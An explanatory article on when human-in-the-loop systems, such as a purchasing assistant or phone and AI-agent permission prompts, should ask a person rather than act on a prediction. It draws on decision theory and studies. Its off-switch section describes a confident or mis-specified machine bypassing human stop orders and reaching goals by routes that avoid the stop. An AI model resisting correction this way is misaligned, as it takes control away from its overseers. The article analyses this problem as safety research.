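# Asking people only about uncertain cases in human-in-the-loop systems

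## What it means to ask only in uncertain cases

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system that relies on a person for part of its work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe an approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data as part of a system's operation. Examples include a cheque reader that passes smudged cheques to a clerk, and a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software for a user) that asks permission before deleting a file.

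Human-in-the-loop systems ask people questions, which the technical literature often calls "queries". A question here is any request for a label, a preference, an approval or a clarification. Each one takes time and attention from people who usually have other work to do. A system with enough of a person's past answers on record can often predict the next one. It should therefore ask only when it cannot predict the answer with enough confidence, because unnecessary questions use up attention needed for the uncertain cases. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "the answer" and how much confidence is enough.

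### A purchasing assistant

In a hypothetical company, a purchasing assistant, a program that handles employees' purchase requests, receives 1,000 requests a week. One manager is responsible for the budget, and the assistant could ask that manager to approve or decline every request.

Half of the requests are routine, such as printer paper or a replacement headset, and take the manager half a minute each. The other half are harder, such as those with an unfamiliar supplier or a price that looks too high, and take a minute and a half each. Asking about everything takes 250 minutes for the routine requests and 750 for the hard ones. The total is 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes, about two working days out of every five.

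Suppose the manager has only 750 minutes. If the assistant handles the routine requests itself, the manager has just enough time to give every hard request its full minute and a half. If the assistant asks about everything, the manager is 250 minutes short and may cut time from the hard requests instead of from routine ones like printer paper.

Routine requests will mostly be predictable, but the two categories don't fully overlap. The manager may need a minute and a half to read a file on a new supplier, yet decline nearly every time. A request for a standing desk may take only half a minute, but the decision may be hard to predict.

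### What an answer is for

An answer can settle the case at hand and train the system for later cases. When the manager approves a laptop, the assistant orders it. The assistant can also save the approval as an example of what this manager accepts, which can change its prediction for the next laptop.

Mitchell and colleagues trace this mixture to once separate traditions. In aviation, a person must prevent unintended harm. In work on autonomous weapons, a person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, a person provides input that trains the model. The user of an AI agent today can fill all three roles at once.

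Which questions are most worth asking depends on whether the assistant is asking to get the current decision right or to learn for future ones. If an employee wants a $40,000 machine of a kind the company will never buy again, the manager's answer matters a great deal now, but the assistant learns very little from it. If an employee wants a $12 gadget that forty others are about to request, the answer hardly matters for that purchase, but it may make the next forty questions unnecessary.

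### The click, the considered judgement and the correct answer

"What the manager would answer" is ambiguous. It can mean the manager's likely click, which is the button they would press when the request appears, perhaps in a hurry or out of habit. It can also mean their considered judgement, which is the answer they would give after examining the case. Either can be wrong, because the correct answer depends on the facts of the case, including facts the manager does not have.

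Suppose an employee submits the same order for ten monitors twice, and the manager, near the end of a long list, clicks "approve". The manager would have declined the duplicate after checking the order history, so the click differs from the manager's considered judgement. In another case, the manager carefully examines and approves a request from a supplier whose paperwork is in order, but the supplier goes bankrupt before it delivers. More attention would not have prevented this mistake, and an assistant that predicted the manager perfectly would repeat it.

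Some questions have no correct answer beyond the considered judgement of the person entitled to decide them. If a manager has the authority to decide whether the team spends its money on training or travel, the correct answer is whatever the manager concludes on reflection.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate is partly to be expected, since most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, but Anthropic also takes it as a sign that many users click without reviewing. A program that always predicted "approve" would match 97% of those clicks and never catch a harmful command. Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that checks whether an action is irreversible,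 destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, rather than predicting whether the user would approve it.

A recorded answer can differ from the correct one, as it sometimes did in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). Lewis and Gale sorted news headlines into categories by looking for strings of letters in each item's keyword field. Their "bonds" category was meant for financial bonds, but it included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond and missed a story about the US Treasury's long-term bonds. A program that reproduced these labels perfectly would still have misclassified some stories. Lewis and Gale accepted this because they only wanted to compare training methods.

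A designer therefore has to decide whether the system should predict the manager's click or the manager's considered judgement. The click is usually the easy choice because the logs already record it. If the manager would have approved a request without considering it, skipping the question loses no real check. But high confidence about the click is not evidence that the request was sound. For most purposes, the considered judgement seems the better target, though it is harder to get data on.

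### Confidence, cut-off, coverage and disagreement

Predictive confidence is the probability the system assigns to having correctly predicted the person's answer. If the assistant puts the chance of "approve" at 96%, it predicts "approve" with 96% confidence, and if it puts that chance at 4%, it predicts "decline" with the same confidence. With only two possible answers, confidence can't fall below 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

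The cut-off is the level of predictive confidence below which the system asks. At or above the cut-off it acts on its own prediction, and the result is an automatic case. Two measures then describe how the system behaves:

- Coverage is the share of all cases that are automatic at a given cut-off.
- The disagreement rate is the share of automatic cases in which the person, if asked, would have answered differently.

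Suppose that with a cut-off of 95%, the system handles 400 of the week's 1,000 requests automatically and sends the other 600 to the manager as questions. Coverage is 40%. If the manager would have answered 8 of the 400 differently, the disagreement rate is 2%. With a cut-off of 99%, perhaps only 250 requests would qualify, and the manager might disagree with one of them. Coverage would drop to 25% and the disagreement rate to 0.4%. Raising the cut-off reduces disagreement but also reduces coverage, and improving both requires better predictions.

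The disagreement rate covers only the automatic cases, so the 8 disagreements are out of 400 requests, not 1,000. Ordinary logs do not contain it, because nobody was asked about those cases. It also depends on how carefully the manager would have reviewed each request. A manager who clicks "approve" on everything would hardly ever disagree with an automatic approval, but the same manager might disagree quite often after opening the files.

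### Where the idea comes from

The oldest version comes from Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which considered how a machine should identify printed characters when worn printing and electrical noise make some of them ambiguous. One application was reading numerals in magnetic ink on business documents. Besides one channel for each possible character, the design had a rejection channel for characters too ambiguous to identify. The designer assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and the machine chose the channel with the lowest expected loss.

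Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the simplest form of the rule, in which the machine rejects a character if the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold. Rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection". This is a cut-off in the sense above, except that the machine predicts the correct character and not a person's answer.

The 1970 paper also contains two results that carry over. If the probabilities are right, the error rate among accepted characters cannot exceed one minus the cut-off. A cut-off of 95% thus keeps errors to at most 5% of what the machine accepts, and usually to fewer, because many accepted characters lie well above the cut-off. The other result is that rejection becomes a worse bargain as the cut-off rises, since it also catches characters that the machine would have read correctly. Write *E* for the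 share of all characters that the machine misreads, *R* for the share it rejects, and *t* for one minus the cut-off. Where the curve is smooth, Chow showed that

d*E*/d*R* = −*t*.

With a confidence cut-off near 50%, about two extra rejections are needed to prevent one error, compared with about twenty near 95%. Likewise, the closer a prediction is to certain, the more questions a manager must answer to change one outcome.

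In Chow's scheme, a person inspects an uncertain case in order to decide that case. Lewis and Gale instead used uncertainty to choose training examples. In their method, which they called uncertainty sampling, a person labels only the examples whose category the classifier is least certain about, and the labels are used only to train the classifier. On news headlines, this reduced the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500. Uncertainty sampling is a form of active learning, in which the system chooses which examples a person labels.

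Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was below a lower threshold, went ahead if it was above an upper one, and asked if it was in between. Doing nothing also reflected a confident prediction that the user did not want help. The two thresholds did not have to be symmetrical, because an unwanted appointment window and a missed chance to help may not be equally bad for the user. Horvitz also factored "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly" into the decision to ask.

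LookOut could gather training data without asking the user anything. If the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading a message, the program stored that message as an example of one that called for scheduling. A system can learn some of what it needs to know about a person from what the person does anyway.

### How the principle can fail

The principle can fail in two ways: the confidence may be wrong, and a predictable answer may still be worth having.

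Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, but Chow conceded that realistic estimates of them are usually hard to obtain. Lewis and Gale listed underestimating true uncertainty among the theoretical failings of methods that, like theirs, rely on a single classifier. In the purchasing example, the assistant may have seen the manager approve two years of orders from one supplier and give the next order a 98% chance of approval, although the supplier has since changed owners and doubled its delivery times. This kind of error tends to last because the assistant sends no question when it is sure, and so receives no correction. If it is unsure without good reason, it wastes a minute of the manager's time, but the manager's answer can correct it.

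A system sometimes needs to ask even when its confidence is well founded. If a purchase is large enough, a 3% chance that the manager would object may justify the minute and a half it takes to ask. Company rules may also require a named person to approve certain spending, and a prediction that the manager would approve does not meet that requirement. Anthropic has moved most of its coding agent's permission prompts to an automatic check, but it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems on which a business runs.

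Asking a question with a predictable answer can also help with later questions. By occasionally asking about a case it considers settled, the assistant can directly check whether its confidence is justified. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that when a system seldom needs intervention, its users lose the ability to engage with it effectively. For example, a manager who has not looked at an ordinary purchase for a year may be worse at judging unusual ones.

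## When a question is worth its cost

Asking a person takes their time but can prevent a wrong decision. A question is worth its cost when the loss it would prevent, on average, is larger than that cost. The simplest version of this calculation uses the predictive confidence *p*, the loss *L* from a wrong automatic decision, and the cost *c* of asking, and it assumes that the person always answers correctly.

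If the system acts on its own prediction, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Over many such cases it loses an average of (1 − *p*)*L* per case, which is its expected loss. If it asks, it pays *c* and makes no mistake. It should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Rearranging gives *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*, so the cut-off is 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose the purchasing manager's time costs $40 an hour and a hard request takes a minute and a half, so *c* is $1. Suppose also that a wrong decision costs the company $20 on average, mostly in staff time spent returning things or resubmitting requests. The cut-off is then 1 − 1/20, or 95%. A $1 question is worth asking at 90% confidence, where the expected loss is $2, but not at 97%, where the expected loss is 60 cents.

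This is Chow's rejection rule with dollar amounts filled in. Under the rule, the classifier abstains when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting (Franc, Průša and Voráček, 2023, *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*). Chow showed that near a 95% cut-off, about twenty extra rejections prevent one error. At $1 per question, those twenty questions cost as much as the $20 mistake they prevent, so the company breaks even at the cut-off.

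The cost of a question also has an upper limit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that rejecting a case must cost less than a random guess would lose on average. With two possible answers and a $20 loss for a wrong one, guessing loses $10 on average, so a question that costs more than $10 is never worth asking.

Many designers pick a confidence threshold without estimating any losses. Horvitz observed that this choice still implies a judgement about losses. A designer who sets the threshold at 99% when a question costs $1 is treating a wrong decision as a $100 loss, and a reviewer can ask whether that figure is plausible.

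### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the manager gives the wrong answer at a rate *h*. Confidence *p* must then refer to the right decision, which is the correct answer where facts settle the matter and the considered judgement otherwise. If *p* only measured agreement with the manager's click, matching a mistaken click would count as a success.

Acting automatically still has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking now costs *c* plus the expected loss from a wrong answer, *hL*. The system should ask when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *hL*, which is the same as

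(1 − *p* − *h*)*L* > *c*.

If the manager is wrong 2% of the time, the cut-off for a $20 loss falls from 95% to 93%. For larger losses it falls by the same two percentage points.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Cut-off if the manager is never wrong | Cut-off if the manager is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | never ask | never ask |
| $20 | 95% | 93% |
| $200 | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| $2,000 | 99.95% | 97.95% |

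If the manager is wrong 2% of the time, the confidence below which the assistant should ask stays under 98%, however large the loss from a mistake. When the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, replacing its decisions with the manager's leads to more errors.

That conclusion is less firm than it looks, because a manager will probably take more care over a $2,000 mistake than a $20 one, so *h* should fall as the stakes rise. The assistant can also keep using its own prediction after the person answers. Lemmer and Corso (2023), in *Evaluating and Improving Interactions with Hazy Oracles*, criticise research on selective prediction for assuming that the person can supply the correct answer. They treat people as "hazy oracles", whose input may be wrong or ambiguous but who can clarify it. When their system asks someone to rephrase a description of an object in a picture, it combines the probabilities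 from both descriptions instead of relying on the better one. The method reduced error by up to 48% across that task and one of tracking objects in video.

The same idea helps with purchases. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that "decline" is right, and the manager, who is wrong 2% of the time, clicks "approve". If their errors are independent, the chance that "approve" is right is about one in three. A second question ("This looks like a duplicate of Monday's order. Approve anyway?") is worth another dollar. If a wrong decision loses $2,000, asking once, and again only after a disagreement, cuts the expected cost from $20 to about $2.60, provided the second answer is as reliable as the first and independent of it. So asking can be worth its cost even when the assistant is more than 98% sure.

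### Different losses for approving and declining

A wrong approval and a wrong refusal rarely cost the same. Suppose a wrong approval costs $50, because the company has to return the goods and pay a restocking fee, and a wrong refusal costs $10, because the employee has to apply again. Let *a* be the probability that "approve" is right, and assume again that the manager makes no mistakes.

- Automatic approval is cheaper than asking if (1 − *a*) × $50 is below $1, which means *a* is above 98%.
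- Automatic refusal is cheaper than asking if *a* × $10 is below $1, which means *a* is below 10%.

The assistant should ask a person when the probability that a request should be approved is between 10% and 98%. It therefore needs 98% confidence to approve a request by itself but only 90% to refuse one. At 94% confidence, for example, it can refuse without asking but has to ask before approving.

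Horvitz derived the two thresholds in LookOut, the scheduling assistant, by the same kind of reasoning. He first considered a system that can only act or do nothing. Each option has an expected utility, an average of how good its outcomes are for the user, weighted by their probabilities. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the action, each forms a straight line, and the lines cross at a threshold *p\**. Setting the two utilities equal gives

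*p\** = (harm of an unwanted action) / (harm of an unwanted action + harm of a missed one).

For the purchasing assistant, this is 50/(50 + 10), or about 83%. If it could not ask, it should approve above 83% and decline below it.

Asking adds a third line to the graph. A needless question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but a user who wants the action would rather not be asked first. The line for asking is therefore highest in the middle range, so there are now two thresholds instead of one. At a probability of 83%, approving and declining both have an expected loss of $8.33, so the middle range disappears only if a question costs more than that.

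Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is rushed, because failing to help does more harm. The cost of asking can also change. If the manager's time is worth twice as much in the week the budget is due, a question costs $2, and the range in which the assistant asks shrinks to between 20% and 96%.

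### Information and value

A designer might be tempted to ask whichever questions have the most uncertain answers. Information theory measures that uncertainty by entropy, in bits. For a two-way answer predicted with confidence *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

An answer that is equally likely to go either way carries 1 bit of information, while one predicted with 97% probability carries about 0.19 bits, because it usually confirms the prediction.

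Suppose asking the manager a question costs $1. The assistant can't tell whether the manager would prefer blue or black folders, and the wrong colour would cost the company $1 in annoyance. The answer would provide a full bit of information, but the expected loss from guessing is only 50 cents, so the question isn't worth asking. Now suppose the assistant is 97% sure that the manager would approve a non-refundable $10,000 deposit to a supplier. The answer would provide a fifth as much information, but the expected loss from not asking is 3% of $10,000, or $300, so the question is worth asking. If a mistake would ruin the company, the question could be worth asking even if the assistant were much more confident.

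In decision theory, the value of information is the expected loss of the best decision without the answer minus the expected loss with it. For a reliable answer, this is (1 − *p*)*L*, before subtracting the cost of asking. Entropy depends on *p* but not on *L*. If the company has a contract with one courier, the system may be completely uncertain which courier the manager prefers, but the answer is worth nothing because it can't change the order.

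When questions with two possible answers all have the same stakes and error rate and take the same effort to answer, ranking them by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by the value of asking. A single confidence cut-off is therefore reasonable for a batch of similar small requests. When the stakes differ, uncertainty alone isn't enough to choose which questions to ask. An answer is also more valuable if it improves later predictions.

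### Whether the person does better on this case

A person's error rate can vary with the type of request, though the discussion so far has treated it as constant. For example, a manager may be an excellent judge of travel requests and a poor judge of software licences. Learning to defer is a family of methods in which a model takes account of the person's strengths and weaknesses to learn when to hand over a decision.

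Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, showed that the older approach, rejection learning, is a special case of their own in which the person's loss is the same on every example. They give the example of a model that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

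Mozannar and Sontag (2020) formalize this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If all errors cost the same and asking is free, the system should defer when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. They also allow the cost of asking to vary between cases. The rule is again (1 − *p* − *h*)*L* > *c*, except that *h* is now specific to each case.

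The assistant is 90% confident about two requests, and a mistake on either would lose the usual $20. One is for a software licence, where the manager is wrong 12% of the time, so asking would increase the expected loss even if it were free. The other is for a trip, where the manager is wrong 1% of the time. Asking about the trip reduces the expected loss by (0.10 − 0.01) × $20, or $1.80, which is more than the $1 the question costs.

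Madras and colleagues tested the approach by predicting reoffending from criminal records and a measure of illness from health records. They simulated the human decision-maker with a second model that had extra information. In one experiment they reversed its answers 30% of the time for younger defendants in the first dataset and for men in the second, which made the simulated person less accurate overall than the model. On the criminal records, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every rate of deferral, and the best combinations of model and simulated person beat either one alone. The system had learned to defer to the simulated person more often on the subgroup where that person was reliable. Real people's mistakes are probably less regular than a fixed error rate for one recorded group, so the gains may be smaller outside a simulation.

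Learning to defer can also change what the model learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model that can only separate cases with a straight line, applied to two groups that each need a different line. Trained on both groups, it fits neither well. If an expert already handles one group perfectly, the model does better to ignore that group and fit the other. Adding a confidence cut-off after ordinary training would miss this improvement, because the model would already have been fitted to cases the expert could handle.

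The main practical difficulty is estimating *h* for each kind of case, which requires both the person's answers and the correct ones. A returned order can reveal a wrong approval, but there is often no evidence of a wrong refusal. People also change over time. Several recent papers, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), cover more complicated arrangements of experts.

The comparison also makes less sense when the right answer is simply the manager's considered judgement, as in the choice between training and travel. The assistant might catch a mistake made in a hurried click, but it can't determine that judgement better than the manager can.

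### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

Learning to defer gives each decision either to the model or to a person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can waste what the one not chosen knows. In its example, two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is correct. The model sees only the first fact and the expert only the second. Each can narrow the four answers to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. If the expert instead tells the model the second fact, the model is right every time.

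The purchasing assistant may have data on a supplier's prices and delivery times, while the manager knows that an office is about to close. It may be better for the assistant to ask "Will the Leeds office still be open in June?" than "Approve or decline?", because it can combine the answer with the data it already has.

Pugnana and colleagues use one model that works without the expert and another that takes the expert's input. The system asks when the input would reduce the expected loss by more than a threshold, which is set by the share of cases it is allowed to ask about. The purchasing manager has 750 minutes a week, enough for 500 questions at a minute and a half each. The assistant should rank the 1,000 requests by expected saving, before the cost of asking, and ask about the top 500. The manager's time costs only $1 a question, but if the 500th question would save $1.80, the effective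 price of a question that week is $1.80, because asking one that saves less would mean skipping one that saves more.

The paper's evidence for richer questions is mixed. The experiment used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. When a simulated expert only labeled each X-ray healthy or not, the new method did no better than learning to defer. When the expert input was instead the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, accuracy improved by up to about 5%.

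That improvement came when the model decided only 10% of cases without the expert. The combined system outperformed both the expert and the model alone only when the expert was consulted on at least 95% of cases, so on this task the extra accuracy still required the expert's attention on almost every case. The richer input also pooled several physicians' opinions, whereas the simple verdict imitated a single physician, so some of the gain may come from more opinions rather than from a better question.

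### When the machine is certain

The same calculation appears in AI safety research on whether a machine would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain whether the action would do so.

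Suppose the robot gives the action a 90% chance of being worth $10 to the person and a 10% chance of costing them $50. Acting immediately is worth $9 − $5 = $4 on average. If the person always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, waiting is worth $9. The difference of $5 is (1 − *p*)*L*, the same expression as before. At 99% confidence the difference is 50 cents, and at 100% it is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both benefit and harm possible.

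If the person makes mistakes, a sufficiently confident robot calculates that it will do better by bypassing them. This is sometimes reasonable. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers should represent a machine's uncertainty accurately.

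Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that a machine can be certain and mistaken. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns what a person wants from the person's behaviour. In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases a programming error reverses a sign, so the machine values the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, and the machine then takes the risky option whatever the person says. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the overall expected value is negative.

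Giving the person a stop order does not help if the machine weighs the order against its own estimate, because by that estimate stopping loses 54 in value. Carey found that a hard-coded stop helps, because the person can order the safe option and then stop the machine if it disobeys. This yields a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can reach its goal by a route on which the stop order is unavailable.

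Carey's numbers are invented, so they show that this failure is possible but not how common it is. They don't contradict the original theorem, which assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct. The dispute is over how safely a designer can rely on that assumption. *Human Control* (2023) later gave conditions under which such a machine does obey, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed. These conditions are hard to meet in a real system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for machines that simply maximise expected reward, in cases where the reward wrongly counts some catastrophic states as good.

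Ordinary systems can fail in a similar way without any sign error. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) studies an assistant that can accept a junior clinician's diagnosis, replace it or ask a senior doctor. An assistant that always picks the option with the lowest immediate expected loss may never ask about a type of case where it is even slightly overconfident, and so may repeat its mistake. If the purchasing assistant reports 96% confidence on requests where it is right 90% of the time, it doesn't ask, because it calculates an expected loss of 80 cents per request when the true figure is $2. With 50 such requests a week, the company loses $50 more than it would by asking a reliable manager.

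A designer can limit the damage with a rule that applies however confident the assistant is, such as sending every order above $5,000 to the manager. Carey's example of a machine that avoids the stop order suggests putting this limit in the payment system. If the limit also covers the combined value of related orders, the assistant can't get around it by splitting a $6,000 purchase into two.

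## Predicting what a particular person would choose

Every rule for when to ask depends on *p*, the predictive confidence, so a system needs a way to predict the person's answer. Most of the evidence on predicting one person's yes or no comes from permission prompts, in which a phone or an AI agent asks whether it may share something like the user's location. These prompts resemble purchase requests because one person has the authority to decide and similar requests recur. There are also far too many requests to ask about each one. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) found that apps on a participant's phone tried to use sensitive data about once every six seconds.

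### Where a prediction comes from

A person's own past answers are the most direct evidence of what they would choose. Android phones and iPhones have used the crudest method, ask-on-first-use, in which the phone asks once per app and type of data, then repeats that answer indefinitely. A slightly better method predicts whichever answer the person gives most often. If the manager has approved 19 of 20 toner orders, the purchasing assistant predicts another approval with about 95% confidence.

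Both methods ignore the context of the request. Someone may share their location with a map they are looking at, but not with the same app when it runs in the background. *SmarPer* (Olejnik, Dacosta and colleagues) measured how much context helps. For at least ten days, 41 people answered prompts on their phones with "allow", "deny" or "obfuscate", which gives the app only partial information, such as an approximate location. The answers took effect, and the 8,521 decisions were later used to compare methods of prediction. Settings that participants had chosen in a survey matched 61% of their decisions, and predicting each person's most frequent answer every time matched 70%. A simple statistical model of each person that included context matched 80%. Of the four cues tested singly, the most useful was whether the app was on the screen. For a purchase, the equivalent might be whether the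 request belongs to a project with money left in its budget.

Other people's answers can fill gaps in one person's record. Collaborative filtering, which is common in recommendation systems, starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of request. Most cells are empty, and the method predicts a missing answer from people whose other answers are similar. Suppose nearly all the company's managers who approve conference travel but decline expensive laptops have also declined standing desks. If this manager does the same for travel and laptops, the assistant can predict a refusal without having asked them about desks.

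Many versions give each person a short list of numbers *u* and each kind of request a list *r* of the same length. The predicted answer depends on the score

*u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + …

Training adjusts the numbers until the scores are high where people said yes and low where they said no. The method can't score a kind of request that nobody has answered, because that kind has no numbers yet.

A language model can predict how a particular person would answer a new request when the developer includes some of the person's past answers in the prompt, along with the requests they were answering. This is called in-context learning, and it requires no retraining. For example, the model can use a manager's refusal of a standing desk to predict their answer to a request for a footrest, even if no manager has ever received a request for one. The model also draws on general knowledge of what people tend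 to accept, which makes its predictions better for typical people and worse for unusual ones.

### Phones that learn their owner's answers

Wijesekera and colleagues used data from 131 people whose phones recorded their behaviour for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the participant would have allowed an access that had just happened. The answer had no effect on the phone. Participants said they would have refused 60% of the time.

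The researchers designed a classifier that acts on its prediction when it is confident and prompts the user when it isn't. It uses the type of data, whether the app is visible, and how often the person has refused in similar situations. To test it on each participant, they trained it on data from the other 130 people and up to 12 of the participant's own early answers, then compared its predictions with that participant's later answers. After 12 answers, the median accuracy was 96.8%, compared with about 85% for ask-on-first-use.

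That median combines two groups with very different results. Just over half of the participants were "Defaulters", who allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything. The classifier was 96.6% accurate for them at the start of this training and close to 100% after six answers. The rest were "Contextuals", whose answers depended on the situation. For them, the classifier needed seven answers to match ask-on-first-use, which was right only 64% of the time. After 12 answers it made 43% fewer errors than ask-on-first-use, which works out at about 80% accuracy. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on people whom a program could predict by repeating their usual answer.

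Confidence helped separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. In a test with about 24 answers per person, the classifier had low confidence in fewer than 10% of its predictions. Of those, 72% were correct, compared with 96.2% of the others. But when requests arrive every six seconds, asking the user about even 10% of them would mean a prompt every minute. A phone therefore has to reuse each answer in similar situations, even if it prompts the user only when confidence is low.

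People may answer differently when a refusal can break an app. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, put a classifier on phones that 37 people used as their main phones for a week. This time the answers took effect, so an app that was refused the microphone, for example, received a recording of whale song. The classifier, already trained on data from the 131 earlier participants, prompted each new user for 12 decisions. The phone then kept prompting so that the researchers could compare the user's answers with the classifier's predictions.

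The study's main result is a 95% match with users' preferences, against 80% for ask-on-first-use. The phones logged more than five million requests, but the match was measured on participants' answers to 1,159 prompts, in a later analysis on a computer. The classifier running on the phones reached a median of 90%, measured on 640 prompts to 31 people. Only four participants received a prompt because the classifier was unsure, one each, which suggests that it was rarely unsure when it was wrong.

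Participants refused only 24% of the prompts, so a program that always predicted "allow" would have matched about 76% of the answers. The classifier improved mostly at predicting permission. Wijesekera and colleagues report an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted refusals that were right with the share of actual refusals the method caught. For refusals it rose only from 0.45 under ask-on-first-use to 0.51 in the later analysis, while the corresponding score for permissions rose from 0.73 to 0.89. A purchasing assistant with this pattern could agree with the manager on most requests and still approve many that the manager would have declined.

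### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent that books a trip may need a passport number, a calendar and a payment card, and may pass each to a different tool. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share in scenarios like this. Participants could answer "always", "never", "yes, but ask me next time" or "no, but ask me next time".

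The researchers tested collaborative filtering and a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, separately and together. The language model received the person's past answers and some background, such as their age range and how much they trusted AI. In the combined version it also received the more confident recommendations from collaborative filtering.

| Method | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy above a strict cut-off | Coverage at that cut-off |
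|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model with past answers | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both together | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The strict cut-off for the combined method was a stated confidence of 0.91. At that cut-off, the method would settle 259 of 1,000 requests automatically, about 15 of them wrongly, and leave 741 to the user. Settling all 1,000 automatically would produce about 149 mistakes. Combining the methods helped only slightly, and collaborative filtering alone did better at the strict cut-off.

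If the purchasing assistant performed like this, even the 259 automatic cases might not be worth automating, because their 94.4% accuracy is just below the 95% cut-off that applies when a mistake costs $20 and a question costs $1.

Wu and colleagues' results also cover only "always" and "never" answers, from the 181 people who gave enough of them. On average those made up about 45% of answers, and in the other 55% people wanted the assistant to ask again. Accuracy on those requests could well be lower, and a correct prediction of "yes" would not show that the person was happy to be left out of the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is needed from whether the user wants to be asked. Booking a ride to the airport may be necessary for the task, for example, but the user may still prefer the agent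 to ask first. In one of the designs it compares, users write standing rules about which kinds of action the agent may take, must not take or must ask about. A manager could similarly write "always ask me about new suppliers", a preference that the assistant could not learn from a list of approvals.

Accuracy varied widely between people. In the study of AI agents, it averaged 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of users and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. It was 49% for one participant, who readily shared data about travel, health and the smart home but usually refused in finance, shopping and social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that examples from one group of topics misled the model about the other group.

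Accuracy also depended on the kind of data. Predictions about hobbies and fitness goals were all correct, while those about payment details were right only 59.1% of the time. When participants were willing to share payment details, the model wrongly predicted a refusal in 87.5% of cases. Payment details were also among the data participants disagreed about most, so other people's answers were a poor guide. A single accuracy figure for the purchasing assistant could likewise hide the difference between near-perfect predictions about stationery and poor ones about deposits.

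### New users and the majority

With no past answers from a user, the combined method of Wu and colleagues was 66.9% accurate. Predicting "share" every time would have been slightly more accurate, since 69% of the scored answers were "always". Answers from one to four earlier tasks raised accuracy to 77.7%, and the full history of 4 to 16 tasks raised it to 85.1%. The first few questions to a new user therefore improve predictions the most.

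Earlier data from phones show the same difficulty. When Wijesekera and colleagues predicted a new user's decisions from other people's answers alone, median accuracy was 66.6% overall and 56.2% for Contextuals, little better than chance. A model that also used data on habits, such as how people locked their screens, browsed the web and made calls, reached 75% without asking the new user anything. However, most of that success was with Defaulters, and accuracy for Contextuals was still only 56%.

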